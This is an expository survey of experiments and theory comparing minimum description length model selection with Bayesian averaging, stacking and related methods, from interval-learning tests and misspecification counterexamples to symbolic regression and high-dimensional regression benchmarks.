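*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) tests MDL on a problem simple enough for an exact search. Each input is a random point between 0 and 1. The true function divides this range into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, and noise flips each label with probability η. For each number of label switches d, a program finds the function with the fewest errors on the m training examples. A selection rule such as MDL then chooses d.

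Their MDL rule minimizes the bits needed per example to name the positions of the switches and the examples that the function gets wrong:

H(d/m) + H(t)

Here t is the fraction of training examples the function gets wrong, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, the number of bits per item needed to mark a random fraction p of a long list.

The researchers compared this rule with two others. Guaranteed risk minimization (GRM) adds a penalty to the training error, based on how far that error is likely to fall below the true error. Cross-validation holds out 10% of the examples and chooses the function that makes the fewest errors on them. With 20% of the labels flipped, the ranking of the three rules depended on the sample size.

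| Training examples | Error rates | Function selected by MDL |
|---|---|---|
| Up to just under 1,000 | MDL has the lowest, sometimes by a wide margin over GRM | Fits every label, including the flipped ones |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | GRM has the lowest, and MDL's stops falling | Still fits every label |
| Above 2,500 | All three are similar | Has about 100 switches |

Cross-validation was never the best of the three, but it stayed fairly close to the best one throughout.

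Fitting every label takes roughly 2η(1 − η)m + 100(1 − 2η)² switches. The first term arises because two neighbouring examples in the same interval have different labels if noise flips exactly one of them. With 2,000 examples and 20% noise, the formula gives 676 switches, which take 1,846 bits to specify and leave no errors to list. A function with the 100 true switches needs 2,017 bits, 573 for the switches and 1,444 for its errors, so MDL selects the function that fits the noise.

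More noise prolongs this overfitting. Comparing the two description lengths in the same way suggests that the true function should start to give the shorter description at about 2,100 examples with 10% noise, 3,300 with 20%, 7,600 with 30% and 36,000 with 40%. At 20% noise, the change actually came earlier, at about 2,500 examples, partly because the best function with 100 switches also fits a little of the noise. At 40%, Kearns and colleagues found that even 15,000 examples were not enough for the change to occur. GRM reached 100 switches at about 1,500 examples with 20% noise, and higher noise delayed it only slightly.

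A slight increase in label noise can even reduce MDL's error, by making it switch from the overfitted function to the true one. Kearns and colleagues predicted this effect for 2,500 examples with less than 1.5% of the labels flipped, and their experiments confirmed it.

Changing the size of the penalty didn't solve the problem. Halving GRM's penalty improved its results in small samples, but GRM then overfitted for even longer than MDL. Increasing MDL's penalty made it slow to add real switches. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any rule based only on the training error and d/m must do badly on at least one of two types of problem, while cross-validation does well on both. However, cross-validation trains on fewer examples, which hurts it if the examples it holds out would have sharply reduced the error.

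### A more efficient code

In *Finding Outpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences*, Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (1999) identified an inefficiency in this MDL code and repeated the comparison with a revised version and with minimum message length, a related method that Wallace helped develop. According to Grünwald, the problem disappears with a more reasonable code. Viswanathan and Wallace's follow-up, *An Optimal Approach to Mining Boolean Functions from Noisy Data* (2003), reported that minimum message length outperformed GRM, MDL and cross-validation over a range of noise levels.

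Encoding the switches less precisely would remove about half of the true function's disadvantage. The original code specifies the exact example at which each switch occurs, although noisy labels can't determine the position so precisely. At 20% noise, misplacing a switch by one example lengthens the encoding of the labels by 0.83 nats on average. Rounding its position to the nearest multiple of five therefore adds about 1.0 nat but shortens the encoding of the position by ln 5 = 1.6 nats. Over 100 switches the net reduction is about 60 nats, or 88 bits, compared with the 171 bits by which the true function trailed at 2,000 examples. The description of the function that fits every label can't be shortened this way, because moving its switches would create errors.

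The marginal likelihood includes a similar saving automatically, because for a model with 100 switches, every switch placement that fits nearly as well as the best one adds to the total. The interval experiment is therefore stronger evidence against one code than against the MDL model as defined by L(m). The experiment also didn't include model averaging.

### When more data never help

In the interval problem, the true function is among the candidates, and MDL eventually finds it. The convergence theorems for MDL and averaging also assume that the truth is among the candidates. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem where it is not, and both methods keep predicting badly no matter how many examples they are given. The numbers below come from one case of their construction.

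1. A fair coin determines the label of each example. The example also has an endless list of binary features, and each classifier simply predicts the value of its own feature.
2. One good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of the examples.
3. All the other classifiers are right on easy examples and guess at random on hard ones. Since 60% of the examples are hard, each of these bad classifiers has an error rate of 30%.
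4. The good classifier has a prior probability of one half. The prior of the bad classifiers falls only slightly faster than 1/k along the list, so naming the kth one takes little more than log₂ k bits.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, about 600 of them hard. A given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the list is endless, so one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ bad classifiers probably makes no errors on the training examples. Describing the data with that classifier takes a little over 600 bits, all used to name it. The good classifier takes one bit to name and about 722 bits to list its 200 or so errors. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier, which will be wrong on 30% of new examples.

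With 10,000 examples, a different bad classifier matches every label, and the total code length is about 6,000 bits with it and 7,220 with the good classifier. This difference grows in proportion to the sample size, so MDL keeps choosing a bad classifier however much data there is. If the good classifier has error rate e and the bad ones have error rate b, this happens whenever 2b is less than H(e). The largest difference between b and e that Grünwald and Langford prove is at e = 0.2, where b can be almost 0.36.

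Averaging fails as well. For this part of the proof, Grünwald and Langford make the bad classifiers wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples. Almost all the posterior weight goes to these classifiers, and a vote doesn't cancel their errors because each is wrong more often than right on those examples.

They also prove that the long-run fraction of errors made by averaging is at most H(e). Whenever averaging predicts the wrong label, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. By the same argument as in Solomonoff's bound, its average log loss per example can exceed that of the good classifier, which is about H(e) bits, only by an amount that becomes negligible. At e = 0.2 this bound on the error rate is 72%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The log-loss guarantee for averaging thus holds in this example, but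 good performance under log loss doesn't ensure a low error rate.

The failure comes from a false assumption about the noise. Grünwald and Langford turn classifiers into probability models by a standard method, which assumes that each classifier's error rate is the same for every input. Here the features reveal which examples are easy, since all the bad classifiers agree on those, so no candidate model describes the labels correctly. The failure remains even if the good classifier makes the best possible use of the features and errs only on hard examples. If one candidate with a constant error rate were exactly true, the posterior would converge on it.

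The example also needs infinitely many bad classifiers that take few bits to name. With a prior that falls as 1/k², the proof requires 4b to be less than H(e). This rules out e = 0.2, although an error rate of 5% could still rise to 7%. If the list of classifiers is finite, both methods eventually find the best one. A search over formulas also has an infinite list and may assume the wrong kind of noise, but nothing suggests that its formulas' errors are as independent as those of these artificial classifiers.

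A different penalty avoids the failure. Grünwald and Langford prove that, with enough data, the error rate approaches the lowest one available if the rule minimizes

t + √[(ln(1/p) + ln m)/2m]

where p is the prior probability of the classifier. With 1,000 examples, the score is about 0.46 for the bad classifier with the perfect record and 0.26 for the good one.

### The weight on model length

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out how much damage such overfitting can do. They multiply the length of the classifier's description by a weight λ and minimize

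λ · log₂(1/p) + m · H(t)

Ordinary two-part MDL has λ = 1. Zhu and Srebro derive a formula for the highest error rate that this rule can approach as the sample grows, over all priors and data sources for which some classifier with positive prior probability has error rate e. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Error rate of the good classifier, e | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
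|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 48% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 20% | 63% | 39% | 27% | 21% |
| 30% | 71% | 46% | 35% | 31% |

For λ up to 1, the formula is 1 − 2^(−H(e)/λ), and a counting argument explains it. A classifier that fits every label can be selected only if its description takes at most mH(e)/λ bits, and there are at most about 2^(mH(e)/λ) classifiers with descriptions that short. A classifier with a true error rate of b fits m random examples perfectly with probability (1 − b)^m. For large m, one of these classifiers is likely to fit every label only if b is at most 1 − 2^(−H(e)/λ). At e = 0.2 and λ = 1 this gives 39%, slightly above the 36% that Grünwald and Langford had reached.

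No fixed weight λ removes the problem entirely. If λ increases with the sample size m, but more slowly than m/log m, the limiting error rate is no higher than e. A weight proportional to √m works well, with the excess error falling roughly as 1/√m. A weight above about 10m can make the rule ignore the data, and its error rate then approaches 50%. If λ shrinks towards zero, the error rate can approach 100%.

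The prior can make a large difference, however. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, studied the case λ = 0, in which the rule selects the shortest computer program that reproduces every label. Zhu and Srebro explain that the limit on its error rate is then the same as in the λ = 1 column, not 100%. One program that reproduces every label combines the good classifier with a list of its exceptions, and the list takes about mH(e) bits. The shortest program can't be longer than this one, so the counting argument applies again.

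### Regression with unequal noise

A similar failure can occur in linear regression. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) generated data in which about half of the points lay exactly at the origin, with no noise, and the rest had normal noise. The candidates included the true regression function, and the only false assumption was that every outcome has the same noise variance.

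Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior moved to larger and worse models as the sample grew, both when averaging over models of different sizes and when using one large model with a prior that shrinks the coefficients. They attribute this to what they call hypercompression, in which an average of poor models has a much lower log loss than any of the models in it. The posterior can then favour models that predict badly on their own.

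Part of the effect arises because the noiseless points halve the estimated noise variance, so every improvement in fit at the noisy points counts twice. With 100 points, BIC normally adds a useless variable 3% of the time, as calculated earlier. Counting improvements double raises this to 13%. Out of 50 useless variables, BIC would then include six or seven instead of one or two. For a fixed list of variables, the penalty grows with the sample and would eventually offset this doubling, but that could take a very large sample.

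The remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes's rule. A learning rate of one half halves the evidence from the data, which cancels the doubling in this calculation. For fully specified models, this has the same effect on selection as setting λ = 2 in a description length. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses the learning rate from the data. It predicts each outcome from the earlier ones and scores the individual models drawn from the posterior, not their average, so hypercompression can't hide their errors. In their experiments, when the standard posterior overfitted, SafeBayes chose low learning rates and predicted much better.

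### Why posterior weights pile up on one model

If no candidate is true, the posterior weights still usually concentrate on one model, even when a mixture would predict much better. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model assigns heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.7. The expected log loss per toss is 0.067 nats lower for the 0.4 model. After 1,000 tosses, its expected lead is about 67 nats, with a standard deviation of 20, so it has practically all the weight. Averaging then forecasts 0.4, although giving the other model a weight of one third would produce the correct forecast of 0.5.

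Stacking chooses the weights by how well the mixture predicts. In the version that Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman describe in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, each model first forecasts every outcome from all the other outcomes. Stacking then finds the weights w_k, none negative and adding up to one, that maximize

Σ_i ln [Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i | all other outcomes)]

The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so two models that fail on different outcomes can both keep a large weight. In the coin example, neither model has free parameters, and stacking brings the forecast as close as possible to the observed frequency of heads. With equal priors, the expected squared errors in the forecast probability of heads are as follows.

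| Tosses | MDL | Posterior averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0213 | 0.0089 | 0.0127 |
| 100 | 0.0141 | 0.0113 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0003 |

Posterior averaging does best with 10 tosses because stacking's weights depend heavily on chance in a small sample. But it does worse with 100 tosses than with 10. Before any tosses, it weights both models equally and forecasts 0.55, with a squared error of only 0.0025. More data make this forecast worse by moving the weight to one wrong model.

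Equal weights can work well in practice too. Clarke and Yao discuss a 1907 contest in which 787 people guessed the dressed weight of an ox, and they treat each guess as the forecast of a separate model. The equally weighted mean of the guesses was closer to the true weight than their median, which Francis Galton had preferred.

Stacking can only combine the forecasts it is given, so it wouldn't help if both coin models gave heads a probability above one half. Cross-validation estimates performance on outcomes like those already observed, so weights that work well for hours 1 to 9 in the thermometer example may be wrong for hour 12.

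### Corrupted inputs

Averaging over neural networks can fail when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used a slow but accurate sampling method to average predictions over the posterior of a network's weights. On corrupted test images, this average could be less accurate than a single network whose weights had the highest posterior density.

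Their explanation concerns inputs that never vary in training, such as the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits, which are always black, with a value of zero. The weights on those pixels don't affect the training predictions, so their posterior is the same as their prior. The single network sets these weights to zero, where the prior density is highest. The average includes networks with random values for these weights, which harm predictions only when noise makes the corner pixels nonzero.

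The resulting errors don't cancel in the average because the networks are nonlinear. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of zero and its input, and its input for a clean image is −1, so it outputs zero. If noise gives a corner pixel a value of 2, and the weight on that pixel has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the average output rises to 0.40. In the single network the weight is zero, so the output doesn't change.

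Izmailov and colleagues found that many approximations to averaging that need less computation don't have this problem. For accurate averaging, they proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, which made the average more robust to many kinds of corruption.

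## Tests on real data

With real data, nobody knows the true formula or the noise level σ, so we can't calculate the excess error. We can only fit each method to part of the data and measure its error on the rest, the held-out data. This is enough to rank methods, because σ cancels when two methods predict the same outcomes. Suppose the true value is f, the outcome is y = f + ε, and the methods predict a and b. Then

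(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (f − a)² − (f − b)² − 2ε(a − b)

The noise ε averages to zero, so the mean difference in squared error estimates the difference in excess error.

The last term can hide the difference in error when the two predictions are close. Suppose the MDL and averaged predictions typically differ by d. If the posterior is right, averaging should reduce the squared error by about d² per outcome, while the noise term has a standard deviation of 2σd. Over M held-out outcomes, the advantage exceeds two standard errors only if M is above 16σ²/d², which is 1,600 outcomes for d = 0.1σ. In the earlier example of two fixed hypotheses with 100 training points, selection increased the average squared error by at most 0.19% of σ², and detecting that increase would take more than 8,000 outcomes. With a small real dataset, we can therefore detect only large differences between selection and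 averaging.

### Friction in rough pipes

In the early 1930s Johann Nikuradse measured turbulent friction in pipes of different roughness. Friction depends on the roughness and on the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the flow with its viscosity. *A Bayesian machine scientist* applies a search program to Nikuradse's measurements and samples more than 18,000 formulas. Many fitted the data very well, and none was overwhelmingly more probable than the others. The paper concludes that predictions should come from the whole collection of formulas.

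At each point they took the median of the formulas' predictions, which minimizes the expected absolute error. They then chose the sampled formula whose predictions were closest to these medians and called it the median predictive model. (This differs from Barbieri and Berger's median probability model, which is a set of variables.) The median predictive model may not be the MDL model. In the earlier example, where formulas with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 predict 1, 0 and 0, the MDL model predicts 1 and the median is 0.

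The researchers hid part of the measurements, in two different ways, and predicted them from 20,000 sampled formulas. The median predictive model was significantly more accurate than three other formula search programs (Eureqa, EFS and EPLEX) and than Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve without a formula. The main article shows the mean absolute errors only in a bar chart. The comparison was fair to the other methods, since Eureqa ran for several weeks in each experiment and evaluated at least 10 trillion formulas, and the researchers used the version of the Gaussian process that gave the best results.

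The main article doesn't report the held-out error of the MDL formula, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from using the whole collection and how much from a better search or a better score. One indirect hint that the collection helped comes from Reynolds numbers far above the measured range, where friction should in theory stop depending on the Reynolds number and follow a particular power of the roughness. The median predictive model showed both behaviors, but many of the sampled formulas did not, so picking one without regard to the others would have been risky there.

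The same article compares formulas from the program with published models on three smaller datasets, about research funding, forces between cells and salmon stocks. On each dataset, at least one of the program's formulas was better than the published model on one of three measures (posterior probability, BIC or cross-validated error) and no worse on the other two. This test is easy to pass for a program that can choose among thousands of formulas, since some will have a low cross-validated error by luck.

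### Newer searches that sample the posterior

Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, use their program PySIPS to evolve 2,000 formulas at once. It initially ignores the data, then gradually increases their influence to full strength, so each formula's share of the final population should roughly match its posterior probability. They tested it on 12 difficult formulas from a benchmark based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Each training set had 500 points, with noise equal to 10% of the median size of the outcome. PySIPS overfitted on five of the 12 formulas, while conventional evolutionary searches overfitted on almost all of them.

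Bomarito and Leser used the posterior to select a single formula for prediction, not to average over several. They tried three ways to choose it: the highest estimated marginal likelihood, the lowest error on extra validation data, and the most frequent formula in the final population. The most frequent formula predicted best, even though choosing it required no extra data. With an exact posterior and equal priors, it would also have had the highest marginal likelihood. The two formulas differed here, perhaps because the search proposes some formulas more often than others, which acts as an unintended prior.

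*Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) trains a neural network to write formulas, one symbol at a time, with probabilities that should match the posterior. The paper tests this program, ERRLESS, on 116 Feynman formulas, with 10,000 training points each and noise of 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the root-mean-square outcome. It measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean outcome. The summary score works out as the average R² over all problems, with negative values counted as zero. ERRLESS scored 0.924, an older Bayesian program 0.702, and two earlier programs based on reinforcement learning 0.873 and 0.893. The score for ERRLESS hardly changed with the noise. Two evolutionary programs, Operon and GP-GOMEA, scored higher, often with much longer formulas.

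On 12 real datasets of 47 to 31,104 rows, ERRLESS scored 0.350, compared with 0.19 for the older Bayesian program and 0.625 for XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees and gives no readable formula. The ERRLESS scores on both benchmarks appear to be for single formulas, since its developers plot them against formula size.

The Feynman benchmark is unlikely to show a benefit from averaging because its noise is so low. By the threshold formula, a constant overtakes a three-parameter formula whose form takes 50 nats more to encode only when σ is about twice the signal's standard deviation with 500 points, or about nine times with 10,000.

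ERRLESS still missed some of the true formulas. In one case it replaced a formula for the energy of an oscillator with its simplest approximation, which had an R² of 0.99. The developers attribute this to the prior's preference for short formulas, but an incomplete search is the more likely cause. With 10,000 points, leaving 1% of the variance unexplained should add hundreds of nats to the description length even at the highest noise level, far more than specifying the longer formula would add.

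The developers also compared a single formula with the posterior average on seven simulated problems, using 20 training points and a noise level of 0.1. The test inputs covered a wider range than the training inputs, so the programs had to extrapolate. The table gives the median R² over ten runs of ERRLESS.

| True formula | Training range | Test range | Best single formula | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
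| 1/√(1 − x²) | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.99 to 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| 2.37x + 3.02 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 4.567eˣ + y | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| sin(y + 2.5x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −0.61 | −5.71 |
| sin x · cos y | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −2.28 | −11.06 |
| √(x² + y²) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0.99 | −9.39 |
| x + sin 5.5x | −0.5 to 0.5 | −2 to 2 | −0.80 | −2.23 |

The single formula predicted better than the average on six of the seven problems. With PySIPS it did better on all seven, and on one of them the R² of the average was below −10²⁷¹. If the test points influenced which formula was chosen as "best", the comparison is biased towards the single formula, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

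The developers explain that a few of PySIPS's sampled formulas grow without limit outside the training range and dominate the mean. If 999 formulas predict 1 and one predicts a million, the mean is about 1,001, while the median is still 1. Log loss is also robust to such formulas, because giving a useless formula a thousandth of the weight raises the loss by only 0.001 nats. On all seven problems, PySIPS had a lower log loss than ERRLESS, even though its mean predictions were far worse.

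These results are consistent with the optimality of the posterior mean, because a prior that allows explosive formulas describes these seven badly. But they show that anyone who averages the predictions of formulas outside the range of the data should check for a few extreme values, or use the median.

### How the prior changes the winner

The prior in *A Bayesian machine scientist* depends on how often each operation appears in a formula but not on how the operations are combined. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, point out that this prior gives sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) the same probability as sin(x₀) + sin(x₁), although a physicist would find the second far more plausible. Their alternative is a simple language model, built from 161 scientific equations, that assigns each operation a probability based on the operation it sits inside.

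Bartlett and colleagues applied the method to measurements of 1,590 supernovae, which show how fast the universe expanded at different times. They wanted a formula for the square of the expansion rate in terms of x, which is 1 plus the redshift. Redshift measures how much the light has stretched on its way to us, so a larger x means an earlier time. Standard cosmology gives θ₀ + θ₁x³. An MDL score that penalizes formulas for using more symbols and more kinds of symbols instead selected θ₀xˣ, which is very short but unlike anything in physics. When the researchers replaced this penalty with the language model, (2x² + 1)/θ₀ came first and the standard formula fourth, 1.72 nats behind. Two other scores, which treat the parameters differently, both ranked another odd exponential formula first.

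These differences are small. If we convert the description lengths into weights, θ₀xˣ has only 44% of the total weight of the top four formulas under the first score, and (2x² + 1)/θ₀ has 62% under the second. The leading formulas also fit the supernova data about equally well. The table shows what three of them predict if each is scaled to 1 today and the x³ term makes up a third of the standard formula's present value.

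| Redshift | xˣ | (2x² + 1)/3 | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 256 | 11 | 22 |

The choice of prior hardly affects the prediction at a redshift of 0.5, but it changes the prediction by a factor of 23 at a redshift of 3. Averaging offers little protection at the higher redshift. Even with a tenth of the weight, xˣ would contribute 26 to the mean, more than the standard formula's entire prediction.

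Bartlett and colleagues also ran simulations with five known formulas, where the noise was half as large as the variation in the signal. The score with the plain penalty did best on the simplest formula, √x, and on two others. The language model did best on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a type of curve common in science, and needed fewer data points to find it. So a prior learned from scientific equations helps when the true formula resembles those equations.

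In tests of ERRLESS on seven simulated problems, the choice among four priors mattered more as the noise increased. At the lowest noise level the summary scores were all between 0.80 and 0.82, but at the highest they ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. The best prior at high noise simply penalized the number of symbols. Some of the spread may be due to chance, because there were few problems and that prior scored higher at the highest noise level than at the lowest.

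### Regression with many predictors

The most direct comparisons of selection and averaging on real data come from regression, where each model uses a subset of the available predictors. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting described Bayesian averaging for linear regression in 1997. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) tested Bayesian averaging against a wide range of selection methods on five public datasets.

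| Dataset | Outcome | Predictors | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Crime rate | 102 | 1,992 |
| Ionosphere | One of two classes | 33 | 351 |
| Sonar | One of two classes | 60 | 208 |
| Ovarian cancer | One of two classes | 1,536 | 54 |
| Colon cancer | One of two classes | 2,000 | 62 |

For the crime data, they trained on 100, 200 or 400 cases and tested on the rest, with 50 random splits for each size. For the other data sets they used cross-validation, repeating the whole selection each time without the test cases. They measured accuracy by the mean log probability each method gave to the held-out outcomes. Every method averaged over the parameters within a model, so differences between the most probable model and the model average came from the choice of predictors, not from plug-in estimates.

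Averaging over all the models predicted better than any selection method. The MDL model usually did better than models chosen by cross-validation or similar criteria, but it did poorly on some datasets. The median probability model did especially badly on the two cancer datasets, because almost no predictor had an inclusion probability above one half.

Simulations gave the same ranking. The simulated data had 15 relevant predictors and 85 irrelevant ones, and noise made up 30% of the variance. With 100 training cases, several of the criteria chose models that predicted no better than a model with no predictors. In some datasets a selected model beat the model average, but only slightly.

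Selection by cross-validation failed because it favors models whose scores are overestimated by chance. Suppose 100 models are equally good, and cross-validation estimates each one's score with an independent error of 0.1. The model with the best estimated score will then seem about 0.25 better than it is. A search through subsets of 2,000 predictors compares far more than 100 models. Piironen and Vehtari therefore recommend a second round of cross-validation, outside the search, to measure how well the selected model predicts.

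The sizes of the gaps appear mostly in plots, but the sonar data give a sense of scale. On those data, averaging beat the model with no predictors by about 0.2 nats per case. A single model needed about 35 of the 60 predictors before one could be confident that it was within 0.01 nats of the average. A model with only three might have come that close, but would probably have done worse.

The priors also influenced these results. For the cancer data, Piironen and Vehtari used priors that set the expected number of relevant predictors to only about one, because a more even prior would have led to overfitting. The tests also used only linear models, so they show that averaging can have a consistent advantage on real data, but not how large that advantage would be for closed-form formulas.

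### The price of an average

Averaging takes more computation than fitting one model, but often not much more than finding the most probable one. Piironen and Vehtari obtained both the average and the most probable model from the same posterior sample. A simple sampler can handle a few thousand predictors, and more refined samplers can handle about a million. In a formula search, the extra work comes at prediction time, when the forecaster has to evaluate thousands of formulas instead of one.

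For science, the loss of readability may matter more. *A Bayesian machine scientist* acknowledges that an average of formulas is not interpretable even if every formula in it is. The paper's median predictive model avoids this problem because it is a single formula, chosen to approximate the collection.

Piironen and Vehtari prefer a method they call projection. They first compute the average, then fit a smaller model to the average's predictions instead of to the data. In linear regression, the smaller model's noise variance is that of the full model plus the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the full model's noise variance is 0.64 and the root-mean-square difference is 0.5, the smaller model's noise variance is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, so its forecasts are suitably less confident. Projection stayed close to the average on all five datasets, and its results varied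 least from one split to another. A forecaster could fit a short formula to the average of many formulas in the same way.

### Explanation and prediction

Chris Wallace and several colleagues saw no conflict between selection and averaging, because they thought the two served different purposes. In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy recommend minimum message length for inferring the process that produced the data, but they think it makes sense to "let all theories have their say" when predicting new data.

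Dowe and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast. A cold front will arrive early tomorrow with a probability of 40%, giving a maximum of 20 degrees, or late, giving 30. The average is 26 degrees, which is almost certainly wrong, while 30 has the best chance of being exactly right. They say that 26 is sensible if the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. Strictly, that holds for the squared error, which averages 24 for a forecast of 26 and 40 for a forecast of 30. The average absolute error is lower for the forecast of 30, at 4 degrees rather than 4.8.

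A second example shows that the best forecast can misdescribe the world even with unlimited data. Suppose we measure each of many objects twice, with the same unknown noise variance σ², and want to predict a third measurement of each. The mean of two measurements has a variance of σ²/2, so the difference between it and the third measurement has a variance of σ² + σ²/2 = 1.5σ². A forecast centred on that mean should therefore have a variance of 1.5σ², however many objects there are. The instrument's noise variance is still σ², which is what minimum message length estimates. Maximum likelihood estimates σ²/2, which is wrong for both purposes.

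Wallace also proposed a standard for judging explanations. He called a method a "false oracle" if no fair test could be expected to distinguish its answers from the truth. Picking a theory at random from the posterior meets this standard, and Wallace showed that the strict form of minimum message length comes close. For prediction, however, a random pick has twice the expected excess squared error of the posterior average.

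Dowe and colleagues add that the theory with the shortest message can still predict very well. In one of Wallace's simulations, which fitted polynomials to 10 noisy points from a wave-shaped curve, selection by minimum message length gave an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 15.8 for AIC. They also cite Rumantir and Wallace, who used minimum message length to choose among 36 weather and ocean variables for forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones and outperformed existing techniques. Both studies compared ways of selecting a model, so they are evidence against AIC and not against averaging.

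The pipe-friction study also used many formulas for prediction and a single formula for understanding. The researchers predicted hidden measurements with the median of 20,000 formulas. To understand the physics, they used Ludwig Prandtl's proposal that a rescaled friction should depend on a single quantity combining roughness and flow, and searched for the most probable formula. TheResult was a short formula, a constant plus two exponentials that decay as that quantity grows, and it fitted all of Nikuradse's original data very well.
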